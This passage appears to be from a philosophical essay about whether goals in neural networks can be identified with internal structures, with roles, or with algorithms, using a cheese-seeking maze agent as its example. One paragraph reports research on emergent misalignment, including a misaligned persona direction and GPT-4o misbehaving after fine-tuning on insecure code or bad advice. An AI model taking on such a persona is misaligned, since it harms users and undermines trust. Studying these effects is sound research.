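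Redescribing networks in this way removes many trivial differences. If two agents record the cheese's position in different channels, the realizer in both might be the channels that the next layer uses to choose a move. A useful rule is that a description picks out a kind of realizer only if something could fill the role without fitting the description. The description in terms of channels meets this condition because an agent could seek the cheese without recording its position in any set of channels. Describing the realizer as "whatever steers the agent towards the cheese" would cover every agent, but only by restating the role.

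### Identities in interpretability research

Polger and Shapiro judge the identity theory by whether our best overall account of mind and brain makes "substantial and important use of identities". We can apply the same test to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

An identity claim can be useful before anyone has proved it. William Bechtel and Robert McCauley argue that scientists usually adopt an identity as a working hypothesis and use it to decide what to investigate. A researcher who supposes that a model's misaligned persona is a certain direction can derive several tests. The direction should grow stronger during training as misbehaviour becomes more common, adding it should produce the whole range of misbehaviour, and removing it should eliminate the misbehaviour entirely. If a test fails, the identity claim needs correcting. Much of the research on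 emergent misalignment has roughly followed this pattern.

But someone who thought that the direction only realizes the persona would run the same tests. The two hypotheses lead to different research when another model behaves the same way but lacks the direction. Someone who thinks the persona is the direction should suspect that the second model has a different disposition and look for differences in its behaviour. Someone who types by role can accept that the second model has a different realizer. Looking for differences would have been useful with GPT-4o, which misbehaved differently when fine-tuned on insecure code than when fine-tuned on bad advice. Even so, researchers comparing separate models usually identify a persona feature by what it responds to and what it causes. Interpretability therefore uses many local claims about what fills a role, but so far makes little use of general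 claims about what a goal is identical to.

Endicott complains that Polger and Shapiro offer few, if any, explicit identities between mental and brain states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this complaint as fair. The philosophers who first defended the identity theory also gave few examples, but they wrote sixty years earlier, and neuroscience has advanced a great deal since.

John Bickle's work on memory consolidation, the process that turns short-term memories into lasting ones, provides a better candidate. Consolidation involves the same chain of molecular signals in flies, sea slugs and mice. Experimenters have altered one protein in the chain to produce animals that can't form lasting memories but still have normal short-term memory, senses, movement and motivation. Aizawa objects that the proteins vary between species, so the mechanism is the same only if we ignore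 those differences.

No comparable result exists for a goal in a neural network. To get one, researchers would need to find a structure that occurs in several separately trained agents and show that removing it eliminates the goal in all of them while leaving their other abilities intact. An agent that stopped heading for the cheese but could still find its way to the exit would be equivalent to Bickle's animals. If it could no longer find its way anywhere, the structure was probably not specific to the goal.

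Goals might also not have separate structures. Lewis makes this point about beliefs, comparing two ways the mind might store them. If someone writes "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" in a list of sentences, we can cut out that sentence and leave the others. If the same information is on a map of Melbourne, any piece that shows Collingwood is east of Fitzroy also shows something about the suburbs' shapes and their common border. Lewis adds that a neural network may be even less like a list of sentences than a map is. If beliefs work like this, we can't say that one belief has its own realizer and causes its own effects.

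A network's goals could be like this too, stored as a single ranking of outcomes across many weights, with no part that concerns only the cheese. Typing goals by realizer would then require comparing whole systems of preferences, and two agents that both wanted the cheese but had different preferences about everything else might have no realizer in common. Steering experiments are some evidence against this, since researchers can often redirect an agent by changing a small part of its activations. But the same change may affect other goals that nobody has tested.

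### Typing goals by algorithm

An intermediate option between behaviour and weights is to count two goals as the same kind when the two systems pursue them with the same algorithm. The algorithm is the procedure a system uses to choose an action, given its goal and its information about the world. One agent might search a map for the shortest route to the cheese, while another might head straight for the cheese and go round walls as it meets them. They will often take the same path, but only the second is likely to wander into dead ends that the map would have shown.

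| Pair of agents | Same goal by a coarse role? | Same algorithm? | Same internal structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-searcher and a copy with its neurons reordered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two map-searchers that encode the map differently | Yes | Yes | No |
| Map-searcher and straight-line agent | Yes | No | No |

To say exactly what it means for a network to use an algorithm, let $N(h)$ be the activations that follow from activations $h$, and let $A(s)$ be the state that the algorithm reaches after state $s$. The network uses the algorithm if there is a translation $m$ from activations to the algorithm's states such that

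$$m(N(h)) = A(m(h)).$$

This means letting the network take a step and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then taking a step of the algorithm. This should also hold when researchers set the activations themselves. If they change the map-searcher's activations so that $m$ gives a new target, its next move should be the one the algorithm would make towards that target. Two networks use the same algorithm if each has some translation into it, even if the two translations are completely different.

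Typing by algorithm is a form of role typing, because it sorts states by how they lead to one another and to action, and any weights that produce the right pattern will do. This is very close to what functionalists mean by realization, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as a match between the relations among a system's states and the relations in an abstract description. The role here is much more detailed than "a state that steers the agent towards the cheese".

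However, the algorithm is one of several ways to fill that coarse role, so it can also count as a kind of realizer. This is why people who agree about how two networks work may still disagree about whether the networks are multiple realizers of a goal. Similarly, Danny Booth worries that very little separates Polger and Shapiro's modest identity theory from traditional functionalism. Once both sides accept functional descriptions of the mechanism, they disagree mainly about how detailed the role should be.

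Typing goals by algorithm keeps much of the advantage of each of the other options. If a new agent uses the same algorithm as an old one, researchers can predict its mistakes as well as its successes, which they could not do from a coarse role alone. They don't need a new theory for each training run, but they do need a new translation before they can find or alter the goal in a particular network.

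This approach can go wrong if researchers allow any translation they like, because they can then read almost any algorithm into a large enough network. Méloux and colleagues found that one tiny network fitted two different algorithms for the same task, even under a strict causal test. Researchers who want to show that two agents share an algorithm should therefore decide in advance which translations to allow, for example only linear ones.
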